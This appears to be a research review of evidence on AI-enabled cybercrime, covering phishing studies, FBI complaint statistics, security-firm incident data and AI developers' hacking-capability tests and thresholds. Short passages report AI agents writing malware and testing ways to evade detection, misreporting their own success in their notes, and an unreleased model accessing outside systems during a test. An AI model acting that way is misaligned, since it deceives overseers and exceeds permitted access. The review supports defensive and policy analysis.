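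The cash-out limit applies here too. To break even at 10,200 recipients, the phisher has to receive about 130 payments of $136. With the 25 payments in the earlier example, he would collect only $3,400 and never recover the cost of the tool. In the compounds, the limit may be the number of senior staff. If AI doubled the number of victims who were ready to invest, the same few specialists would have to persuade twice as many people to hand over their savings, unless the syndicate trusted AI with that job too.

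Heiding and colleagues left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and acknowledge that their profit estimates are probably too high as a result. Their experiment also could not test whether a bank would stop the payment. One of the seniors who clicked in the California study, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently been deceived by a real scam, but the criminal got nothing because the doctor's bank declined the transaction. In a phishing experiment, he counts as a success for the attacker.

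The Braunschweig researchers also had the university's spam filter let all their emails through, though this may matter less than it seems. When they separately ran 3,949 of the emails through the university's filtering systems, the systems flagged one. A real campaign would have more trouble over time, because defenders can block a sender once they recognise it. Romance scam messages contain even less for a filter to detect. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' moderation tools on 250 simulated conversations from the friendly early stages of such scams, and none of the tools identified any of them as a scam.

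Experiments could understate or overstate how persuasive real scams are. Researchers are not allowed to take people's savings, impersonate their real colleagues or keep up a fake romance for months, and a criminal who does all three may be far more persuasive than any experiment. But volunteers risk nothing by installing an app, and many would hesitate if the same stranger asked for $10,000.

BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the Braunschweig team work, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some of their accounts, and to limit what an intruder can do with one. These limits protect a university equally well whether the phishing email took seven minutes or 45 seconds to write.

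## Crime statistics and security firms' data

Crime statistics count people who have lost money, which phishing experiments can't do because they end when someone clicks. If AI has made cybercrime much cheaper, the number of victims or the size of their losses should eventually rise. The most detailed official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the public reports online crime. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to count complaints that involve AI.

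### AI in complaints to the FBI

IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with total losses of $20.9 billion. It labelled 22,364 of them (2.2%) AI-related, and these accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses.

The average loss in AI-related complaints was about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of this difference comes from investment scams, in which victims put money into fake schemes. These scams cost victims far more than most crimes, and they made up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Without them, the average loss was about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

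| Crime | Share of complaints that mention AI | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI-related complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 6.0% | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | 0.5% | $123,000 | $224,100 |
| Fake technical support | 1.2% | $44,700 | $33,900 |
| Romance scams | 2.7% | $40,100 | $30,400 |
| Extortion | 2.0% | $1,400 | $1,700 |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a company's boss or supplier to redirect a payment. The high average loss in AI-related cases comes from only 135 complaints, so a few large thefts could distort it. In romance and technical support scams, victims who mentioned AI lost less than usual. Some may have noticed a fake voice or picture and stopped paying sooner.

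### How IC3 decides that AI was involved

IC3 counts a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI. Its analysts review complaints and add descriptive labels, but they work from what the victim reported, so the count depends mainly on whether victims noticed AI and mentioned it.

Victims can mention AI in their complaints even when the criminals did not use any. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a British victim who lost hundreds of thousands of pounds to DAIQ Wealth, a fake investment platform that supposedly ran on AI. The scammers spent months giving "lessons" about AI in group chats, and a different person operated each false identity. If an American reported the same scheme to IC3, the complaint would almost certainly refer to AI, although AI was only the bait. Investment scams account for 71% of the $893 million in AI-related losses, so fraud of this kind could make up a substantial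 part of the total.

The opposite mistake, not realising that AI was used, is probably more common. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 scam workers about AI, and all of them had used ChatGPT every day, but few of their victims could have known. The FBI reports that AI-related losses were $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap between the two figures does not demonstrate it, because the gap would be the same if most scammers worked without AI.

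Loss totals are also a poor measure of some of the worst crimes. IC3 received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion in 2025. People under 20 made 11,316 of them and lost about $1.3 million, an average of $115 each. If fake sexual images doubled the number of teenage victims, total losses would hardly change.

beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America put the true cost of online crime in 2025 at $148.2 billion, and AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, so the federation seems to have scaled up the FBI's figures to allow for unreported crime. The $6.3 billion is therefore not independent evidence, and any error in the FBI's AI label carries over into it.

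### Losses before and after ChatGPT

The FBI did not use the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so the label cannot show a trend, but total losses can. They more than doubled from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that year. They then took three years to double again. In dollars, growth was slightly faster after 2022, at about $3.5 billion a year compared with $3 billion. A forecast made in 2022 by extending the earlier dollar trend, with no allowance for language models, would have come close to the 2025 total.

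This does not rule out an effect, since losses might have levelled off without AI. The figures for individual crimes help a little.

| Crime | Complaints, 2023 | Complaints, 2025 | Average loss, 2023 | Average loss, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 39,570 | 72,984 | $115,500 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 21,489 | 24,768 | $137,100 | $123,000 |
| Romance scams | 17,823 | 23,159 | $36,600 | $40,100 |
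| Impersonating officials | 14,190 | 32,424 | $27,800 | $24,600 |
| Fake technical support | 37,560 | 47,794 | $24,600 | $44,700 |

Investment scams and the impersonation of officials claimed more victims, while the loss per victim hardly changed. Cheaper attacks could explain this, but so could more workers in the scam compounds. Business email compromise barely grew, although AI should help criminals write convincing business letters and imitate the boss's voice. But these gangs steal $123,000 at a time, so they could already afford to write each email by hand.

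Who reported phishing, or how IC3 recorded it, almost certainly changed between 2023 and 2025. People over 60 filed 2,856 of the 298,878 phishing complaints in 2023, less than 1%, and 48,064 of the 191,561 in 2025, or 25%. The fall in total complaints and the rise in losses from $19 million to $216 million are therefore weak evidence that phishers sent fewer messages and made far more from each.

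The FBI's figures cover fraud much better than break-ins. Companies reported only $32 million in ransomware losses in 2025, and the FBI warns that this total is artificially low because some companies give no figure and it excludes lost business. An annual study of data breaches by Verizon, an American telecoms company, suggests that losses were much higher. *Verizon DBIR* (DeCarlo, 2026) reports that 31% of ransomware victims paid, and that the median ransom was $139,875. If 31% of the 3,611 companies that complained to the FBI had paid that amount, they would have lost about $157 million in ransoms alone.

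Very large thefts can be missing from IC3's figures. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, but none of IC3's hacking categories adds up to that much. The $6.3 billion taken from Binance in October 2026 equals 30% of all the losses IC3 recorded in 2025, so one such theft can matter more than any yearly change in ordinary fraud.

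### How attackers get in, and how fast

According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of breaches in 2025 began with attackers exploiting a software flaw. This method overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the study's 19 years. Verizon says AI is helping attackers exploit known flaws within hours instead of months.

In the same year, ENISA attributed about twice as large a share of unauthorised access to exploited flaws. The two organisations counted different incidents in different places. When two careful counts differ this much, neither can be used to detect an AI effect of a few percentage points.

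The evidence that attackers are moving faster is stronger than the evidence about why. Sophos describes a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a product that controls how mobile devices reach company systems. Attackers used it within 24 hours of someone publishing a working demonstration, so they needed little help from an AI model. Attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that connects companies to AI models, 36 hours after its disclosure. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, evidently expects more attacks this fast. In June 2026 it gave federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, and cited AI as one reason.

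The security firm VulnCheck had recorded more than 100,000 security flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

The share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady, but their number rose from fewer than 700 the year before to 1,400 (1.4% of 100,000). If AI had only helped researchers find thousands of obscure bugs that nobody would bother to attack, the share should have fallen. The figure for 2026 may still rise, since attackers sometimes start exploiting a flaw months after its publication.

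This is some of the best statistical evidence that AI is changing what attackers exploit. But the share, like ENISA's figure, mixes N-days with zero-days, so it does not show how many of the exploits were new methods.

Verizon's report also includes an analysis of AI misuse, which it produced with Anthropic. According to jcmunera (2026), a personal blog on security, the analysis covered 793 people or groups who misused Claude between March 2025 and February 2026, and fewer than 1% of them were rated as high or critical risk. TechTarget reports that fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. theCUBE Research's *Verizon’s 2026 DBIR and the Gap Between Risk and Response* (2026) reports that phishing made up 44% of AI-assisted attempts to get into systems.

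These results describe accounts that Anthropic banned, not Verizon's breaches. Guru and colleagues' study of 832 accounts covers one more month but draws on largely the same records, so the two should count as one piece of evidence. The 2.5% is also weak evidence about new flaws, because the catalogue's entries are too broad to separate them from known ones.

### What security firms count

Sophos protects more than 625,000 organisations and investigates thousands of incidents a year. It concludes that attackers are using AI to speed up familiar operations, and that evidence of entirely novel attack types "remains limited rather than absent". It thinks the evidence may grow as AI models improve.

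In Sophos' main example, from May 2026, an attacker who had connected a rogue device to a customer's network used about a dozen AI agents to write malware and test it against three security products, including Sophos' own. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and tried more than 70 ways of avoiding detection. They recorded near-universal success in their notes, which the evidence did not fully support, but the attacker went on to steal data and deploy ransomware. Malware developers have always done this kind of work, but Sophos estimates that the agents did it in days instead of weeks.

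The investigators knew about the agents only because the attacker left his tools on a machine they could examine. Sophos writes that AI use doesn't show up in the records of many incidents, and that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security firm can prove. A program written by AI can behave exactly like one written by a person on the victim's computer.

CrowdStrike, one of Sophos' competitors, reported an 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks. This is consistent with Sophos' conclusion, because criminals can use AI in far more attacks without creating new kinds of attack. But the percentage is hard to interpret without the number of attacks, since a rise from 100 to 189 would matter far less than a rise from 100,000 to 189,000. Better detection may also account for part of the increase.

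ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) cites IBM's estimate that attackers used AI in one in four data breaches, up 56% from the year before, which implies about one in six in 2025. IBM counts both deepfake impersonation and AI-enabled malware. Its figure is more than ten times the share of complaints to the FBI that are AI-related. Part of the gap arises because companies employ people to investigate breaches, while most fraud victims have no one to investigate for them. The rest probably reflects different definitions of AI use.

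All three companies sell protection against these attacks, so Sophos' less alarming finding deserves somewhat more trust.

### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware

In April 2025 the MIT Sloan School of Management published a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, with Safe Security, a company that sells tools for managing cyber risk. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them (80.83%) to "AI-enabled" criminals. The paper's opening summary makes the much stronger claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks.

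The researchers classified gangs as AI-enabled and then counted every attack by those gangs. Eight gangs account for all 2,272 attacks counted this way. LockBit carried out 815 of them, so classifying it as AI-enabled added 29 percentage points to the result. If one member of LockBit had used a chatbot to translate one ransom note, the method would have counted all 815 attacks as AI-enabled. The method is especially unsuitable for ransomware because each gang's affiliates carry out attacks in their own ways.

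The evidence that the gangs used AI was also thin. For Akira, which had 314 attacks, the paper cited a web page whose title described the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", but 2025 was after the period in question. The paper also listed WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered attacks, though both spread in 2017 by following fixed instructions.

The figure spread, and TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* (2025) put it in the headline as if it measured the software itself. Security researchers who read the paper's method criticised it. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the gangs, called the findings "almost complete nonsense". He objected that the paper described Emotet as AI-driven, when by his account that malware operation had not existed for years. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, wrote that he had laughed at the title and then laughed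 harder at the methodology.

MIT Sloan took the paper down and put up a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). The school also removed references to the paper from an article on its website, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. Siegel defended the paper's main points, which he said were the growing use of AI in ransomware, the need for a way to measure it, and the steps companies could take to prepare.

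He was right that nobody had a way to measure it. The FBI's figure has the same problem. Only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025 (0.4%) mentioned AI, but victims don't know how the attacker wrote the program. The true share in those years could lie almost anywhere between the two numbers, and knowing it would still not show whether AI had made the attacks any different.

### Comparing the data with the predictions

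The older economic studies and Carlini and colleagues both predict more attacks, so the growing number of investment scams does not help to choose between them.

Loss sizes should be more informative. If language models were helping gangs find what each victim would pay most to protect, ransoms should rise, but DeCarlo reports that the median fell. The drop is evidence against such help only if gangs kept attacking similar companies. If cheaper attacks lead gangs to target smaller companies too, the median can fall even if every company pays more than it would have before. Suppose a gang used to collect $200,000, $300,000 and $400,000 from three companies. With AI, it collects 10% more from each of them, plus $50,000 from each of four small firms. The median drops from $300,000 to $50,000, although the gang earns more from each of the original three.

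Sophos has seen at least one attempt at a tailored demand. During negotiations with a victim of the DragonForce ransomware, the attackers produced a detailed report on the stolen data, including the personal information in it and the legal risks. Sophos strongly suspects that AI wrote the report. This resembles what Carlini and colleagues expected, but no published total separates tailored demands from standard ones.

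Herley's argument implies that more sceptical people should begin to lose money, but IC3 records complainants' ages and not their scepticism. Losses among people over 60 rose by 59% in 2025, compared with 26% for all ages, and that rise made up about two-thirds of the total increase. AI-related complaints account for 4.5% of older people's losses, almost the same share as for the whole population, so the AI label is not evidence that AI caused the surge.

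Faster exploitation and the doubling in exploited flaws are the best evidence for Carlini and colleagues' argument. If the old constraints still held firmly, we would expect attackers to have kept using a small set of ageing exploits. But the Verizon and FBI figures cover 2025, before the most capable models existed, and only VulnCheck's count and some of the security firms' cases extend into 2026.

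### Why no series isolates the effect of AI

Other changes happened at the same time as the spread of AI. Cryptocurrency makes it easier for criminals to cash out, and complaints involving it accounted for $11.4 billion in 2025, more than half of all reported losses. The FBI blames organised groups in Southeast Asia for most cryptocurrency investment fraud. Verizon (2026) estimates that the typical insurable loss from a cyber claim rose from roughly $60,000 in 2019 to roughly $100,000 in 2024, and most of those years came before criminals had AI agents.

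There is also no group of criminals without AI to compare with, because ChatGPT became available to most of the world's scammers within a few months. To measure AI's effect, investigators would have to find a crime that AI helped in some places or languages but not in others.

Translation may offer a way to detect AI's effect on fraud. AI translation did little for scammers who write in English, because they already had English speakers or templates, but it should have made scams much easier in languages that few gangs spoke. If losses rose faster after 2022 in countries where those languages are spoken than in English-speaking countries with similar banks and similar use of cryptocurrency, AI would be a likely cause. IC3 cannot run this comparison, since most of its complaints come from the United States. The comparison would require police data from several countries that have all used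 the same definition of fraud since before 2022.

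## What AI developers test for before release

AI developers test what a new model would allow an attacker to do. They run dangerous-capability evaluations, usually before release, to find out whether the model could help cause serious harm. The largest developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold.

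Tests can show that a model is able to create a new attack before any criminal has used it to do so. They are less useful for predicting what criminals will do with that ability, partly because most tests measure the limit of what a model can achieve and few measure how much each success costs.

### Tests of the model alone

The simplest tests of hacking ability are capture-the-flag exercises. A tester hides a piece of text, called the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or computer, and the model passes if it breaks in and finds the flag. Scores have risen quickly. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and its later model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

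Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model that scores below 75% in every category of simple exercises counts as moderate risk or lower, and Meta does not need to run the harder tests. The score is the chance that the model succeeds at least once in ten tries, so a model that solves an exercise on only 13% of its tries scores about 75% on it (1 − 0.87¹⁰).

This makes sense for a test meant to catch any sign of danger, but it ignores the cost of failed tries. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strong model solves a problem every time for $200, while a weak one solves it on 13% of tries at $2 a try. The weak model needs about eight tries on average, or about $15 per success. The strong model scores better, but a criminal who can easily check which tries worked has little reason to pay for it.

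In harder tests, the model has to find a flaw in real, widely used software or build a working exploit for one. These tests are the most relevant to new methods, because finding the flaw and building the exploit make up most of F, the fixed cost of a new attack. Meta describes the danger as AI finding and exploiting, for much less money or time, flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more to find. But its example of a result that would confirm the danger is one working demonstration against a critical flaw in popular software, whatever the demonstration cost. Meta says only that it "may" take monetary costs into account.

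Testers also build networks of computers for a model to attack. The model has to get in, gain higher privileges, move to other machines and reach a goal. This tests whether it can link the steps of an attack chain. In the study by Guru and colleagues, that ability set the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 apart from less dangerous accounts. Meta would rate a model as high risk if, given ten tries, it got through even one realistic corporate network without setting off an alert.

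Such a result would matter much more to a gang attacking many companies than to a spy with one target. If an intrusion passes five points where security software might notice it, and the model evades each of them half the time, it gets through unnoticed once in 32 attempts and has about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A spy targeting one ministry may get only one attempt, because the first alert warns the defenders. A gang that attacks 10,000 companies would get into about 300 of them unnoticed.

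### Tests with people

None of these tests includes a criminal, so they cannot measure uplift directly. A developer can do that by running a trial in which some people attempt a task with a model and others without one. Meta calls these trials uplift studies and lists them among the more thorough checks it may run on a model that does well in simpler tests.

In a hypothetical trial, 40 beginners try to break into a test network, half of them with the model's help. Of the 20 with the model, 8 succeed, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. This result suggests that the model would enable attacks by people who could not carry them out before. If professionals all succeed either way, but take four hours with the model and ten without it, the model makes the attack cheaper by saving labor. A trial can therefore measure hours of work as well as success.

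Like any estimate of uplift, the result depends on what the model is compared with, and a developer could hardly give rented criminal tools to the volunteers who work without it. Trials are also slow, so a developer that releases a new model every few months may not have time to repeat them.

For fraud, the closest equivalents are the academic phishing experiments, which recorded how many people clicked and what each email cost. A developer's test of persuasion would more likely resemble the romance-scam study by Gressel and colleagues, which tested whether talking to a model for days changed what volunteers did. That kind of test measures how persuasive a model can be with someone already talking to it, but does not cover finding victims or collecting their money.

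### Where developers draw the line

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the 2025 version of its rules, defines two levels for each danger the company tracks. High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ways. This is close to the distinction between cheaper or wider attacks and new methods. OpenAI treats new methods as more dangerous. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards for a High model before release, but for a Critical model while it is still being developed.

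OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classifies a model as Critical for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI wrote a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. It has three tiers for hacking, and the top one is worded almost identically to the Critical level. Bottom-tier models give no more help than public sources do, or give real technical help with known methods. Middle-tier models let small organisations attack on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Much of the activity in threat-intelligence reports, such as help with writing malware, belongs in the bottom tier.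 The case of the French-speaking hacktivist, whose agents helped him get into at least 14 organisations, looks more like the middle tier.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 rules, criticises the High threshold as vague and points out that it requires automation, although AI might help human hackers enormously before it can replace them. This fits several of the intrusions investigators have reconstructed, in which people still directed every step. The commentary treats misuse in general as less of a concern, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and developers will notice it. The banned accounts support this for models that a company runs itself, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

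Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a single threshold for helping attackers. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale. Google measures that help against a world without generative AI, so a model does not get a better rating just because other companies sell equally dangerous ones. But when Google decides whether to release a model that has reached the threshold, it considers what other public models can do. If they are as capable and have weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own model adds little risk.

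Anthropic has published some of the most detailed accounts of AI-assisted hacking, but its main policy has no threshold for hacking. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage human control, and automated research. Anthropic reserves this policy for catastrophic risks such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It still tests its models for hacking ability, and covers hacking in a separate framework that it wrote to comply with California's law.

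Meta names three outcomes it wants to prevent: cheaper or easier cyberattacks that cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, automated exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software, and fraud on a very large scale. Each must be "net new", meaning that the same people could not cause it at the same scale and cost using existing tools without general-purpose AI. An old crime can count as net new if AI makes it much bigger or cheaper.

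| Developer | Threshold for hacking | Measured against | Treatment of large-scale fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High for scaling up existing attacks, Critical for new ones | For the bottom tier, publicly available resources | No threshold, monitoring after release |
| Google | One level, based on added severe harm | A world without generative AI | Covered only if it meets the threshold for manipulation |
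| Anthropic | None in its main policy, but a separate framework covers hacking | Not set in its main policy | No threshold in its main policy |
| Meta | Two outcomes, one for cheaper attacks and one for unknown flaws | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | An outcome of its own |

### Fraud and persuasion

OpenAI used to track persuasion alongside hacking and weapons in its *Preparedness Framework*. In 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address the risk through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The change did not remove a test for fraud as such, because a scammer must also find victims and receive their money.

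Persuasion came back as "harmful manipulation" because of the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the framework is meant to satisfy, names the same four. Neither lists fraud as a separate risk. OpenAI's examples of manipulation are influence operations and election interference. The company calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand.

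A single friendly message to a lonely person looks the same whether a scammer or an honest admirer sent it, so a test of the model's writing would not distinguish the two. The pattern across thousands of conversations might, but only monitoring can reveal it, and monitoring begins after the model is in use. It also does not reach criminals who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm also fits large single thefts better than scams with many victims. It includes a model's contribution to more than $1 billion of losses from a single incident. The thefts from Bybit in February 2025 ($1.5 billion) and from Binance in October 2026 ($6.3 billion) were both large enough. A gang that runs investment scams would need about 8,400 victims with the average reported loss to reach $1 billion, and OpenAI would have to treat all those losses as one incident.

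Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In the current version, a model reaches it if it can substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in "high stakes contexts" over the course of a conversation, and severe harm would probably follow. An AI that can win a stranger's trust over a week and then persuade him to invest his savings might qualify, if Google counts savings as high stakes. Google describes the threshold as exploratory and recommends only moderate security for a model that reaches it, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

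Meta gives fraud the most attention of the four developers. Its third outcome is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams". In the scenario behind it, a scam operation uses AI to choose victims, write messages, build trust, coordinate accounts on several platforms and move the money, with much less cost or time than would otherwise be possible. Meta's two examples of dangerous abilities come from the parts of such an operation that are hardest to scale. In one, an AI moves stolen money through chains of accounts and adapts to banks' checks against money laundering. In the other, it runs tens of thousands of realistic social media and financial accounts with little human help.

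This is close to the economists' view of what limits fraud. If Florêncio and Herley are right that money mules are the bottleneck, a model that launders money would help criminals more than one that writes better phishing emails. The growing interest in phone farms on criminal forums supports this view. For hacking, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly recommends that companies look for the bottlenecks in an attack that AI could remove.

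Meta's fraud rules are less definite than its hacking rules. Meta undertakes to identify the largest bottlenecks with the help of experts, test whether a model could remove them, and set a threshold for each, but it sets no pass mark comparable to 75% on simple exercises. Fraud also doesn't clearly meet another of Meta's conditions, that a catastrophe must be immediate or impossible to remedy, because most scams build up slowly and banks reverse some of the payments. The condition is easier to meet when victims pay in cryptocurrency, which is harder to recover. Meta may have included fraud anyway because it runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and has to deal with scammers there whatever its AI models can do.

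### Results from 2026

Guru and colleagues wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026, came close to the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and concluded that the model was a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

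An attacker has to find an unknown flaw before he can exploit it, but he can use the fix for a published flaw to locate it. A model that is much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them therefore makes attacks on known flaws cheaper before it makes zero-day attacks common.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on simulated network attacks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. The institute had already tested Mythos Preview, and it took the new result as a sign that gains in cyber ability were not limited to one family of models. If two companies' models can do this, keeping criminals from using one of them gives less protection.

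On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next major model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra and confirmed the rating, the first Critical rating for an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a suitably equipped Astra can discover unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and develop new exploits for them without step-by-step human direction. By the definitions used here, OpenAI was saying that its model could produce new methods.

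Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, compared Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives average success rates on short exercises from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Type of exercise | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

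A score of 100% means the exercises are now too easy to measure how much better the next model is. Astra also solved a longer scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see the model succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's threshold refers to "hardened" rather than "fully hardened" systems, so the two findings are compatible, but they show how much a rating depends on what counts as a well-defended target.

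Anthropic's results later in the year are harder to compare, because each company uses its own tests. In the system card, a report released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says they have the strongest overall hacking ability of any models it had released. Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests in the card, including one based on the Firefox browser.

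Testing such models has itself become risky. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed outside systems during an internal hacking test. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened its safeguards, and began another rewrite of its safety rules, so its thresholds may change again. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in its own hacking tests. Realistic tests give better evidence about real targets, but they are also the most likely to harm someone.

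### Why a high score does not predict crime

A model that can find a zero-day gives criminals a new option, but they will take it only if it pays better than the options they have. Allodi and colleagues found that mass attackers kept using the same exploit for years because it still earned money. Astra's rating does not change what an old exploit earns. The rating suggests that F has fallen, but without a price it does not show whether F has fallen far enough for an ordinary gang to change its methods.

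Tests can overstate how much a model would help a criminal. Meta, for example, usually tests a version without safeguards to measure the worst case, whereas a criminal who signs up for the finished product faces refusals, monitoring and a possible ban. The tests also end when the model finds the flag or reaches the target machine, before a real thief would have made any money.

Pre-release tests can also understate what attackers can do with a model. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better tools and ways to use it. Attackers can combine several models and try an attack on thousands of victims, whereas the testers had one simulated network.

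What attackers asked for may be a better guide to demand. Most of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied used Claude to work on avoiding detection, and few used it to move through a network. Astra hardly improved on its predecessor at avoiding detection, so if demand stayed the same, its large gains in other areas would help relatively few of these people. But people may avoid asking for things that a model does badly, and the accounts date from before March 2026. As models became better at attacking whole networks, more attackers may have begun to use them for that.

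Most criminals may not need the models that developers test most thoroughly. OpenAI wrote in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) that criminals do not need the most advanced models to cause real harm, and that "even capable mid-tier systems" can give them a meaningful advantage. The scam workers in Southeast Asia mostly wanted translations and draft replies, which a model can supply even if it can't solve capture-the-flag hacking exercises.

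## Should testing put ordinary crime at scale first?

Many criminals can profit from a model that would fail the hardest hacking tests, so some researchers argue that developers put too much effort into those tests. They reason that criminals have so far used AI mostly to make familiar attacks cheaper, and that tests should follow observed harm. They conclude that developers should first measure how much a new model cuts the cost of ordinary crime, how much it speeds up the work, how often beginners succeed with it and how many victims one criminal can handle. Peak capability, the most difficult attack the model can carry out, would come second.

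The evidence for the first premise is good, at least for criminals who work for profit. Most of the objections concern the second premise, which is a judgement about what tests are for. The argument also depends on a third premise, that developers can do something about it if they learn that their model makes fraud cheaper.

### The case for measuring cost

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger of AI in hacking is that steps that used to take a lot of time, money or skill will take very little. They reviewed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack. For each type, they used Mandiant's records and experts' estimates to identify the bottlenecks, the steps that attackers find hardest. They say a test should then measure how much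 AI reduces the time, money or skill those steps take. They compare this to measuring inflation, where a statistics office tracks the price of a fixed basket of goods. A developer would track the time, money and skill needed for a basket of attacks from one model to the next.

Choosing tests this way draws attention to neglected steps in an attack. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40% of the exercises on hiding an attacker's activity and identity, but only about 6% of those on exploiting flaws, which testers had studied much more. Most of the accounts Anthropic banned had worked on avoiding detection. However, while Rodriguez and colleagues describe how to measure a fall in cost, the scores they report are success rates, which mostly show which exercises the model could solve.

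Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a high score doesn't by itself mean high risk, because risk also depends on whether criminals would adopt the technology and how much damage they would do with it. Criminals are likely to adopt it if it saves money, lets them attack more people at once, is easy to use or helps them get past defences.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask during an intrusion. Three leading models of the time answered at least 90% of them, and between 33% and 55% of the answers were correct. The researchers rated the risk as moderate because the models sped up known techniques but did not enable a complete novice to carry out an attack. The rating applies to chatbots, and agents that run commands themselves could deserve a higher one.

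Since 2013, thousands of papers have studied how to fool image-recognition systems by calculating tiny changes to a picture. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a criminal causing harm this way, and note that people who want to fool such a system usually do something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates yearly losses for nine kinds of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. With the AI systems of late 2025, estimated losses rose most for phishing by amateurs. Estimated losses from espionage by the most capable states fell, because the estimators thought AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers.

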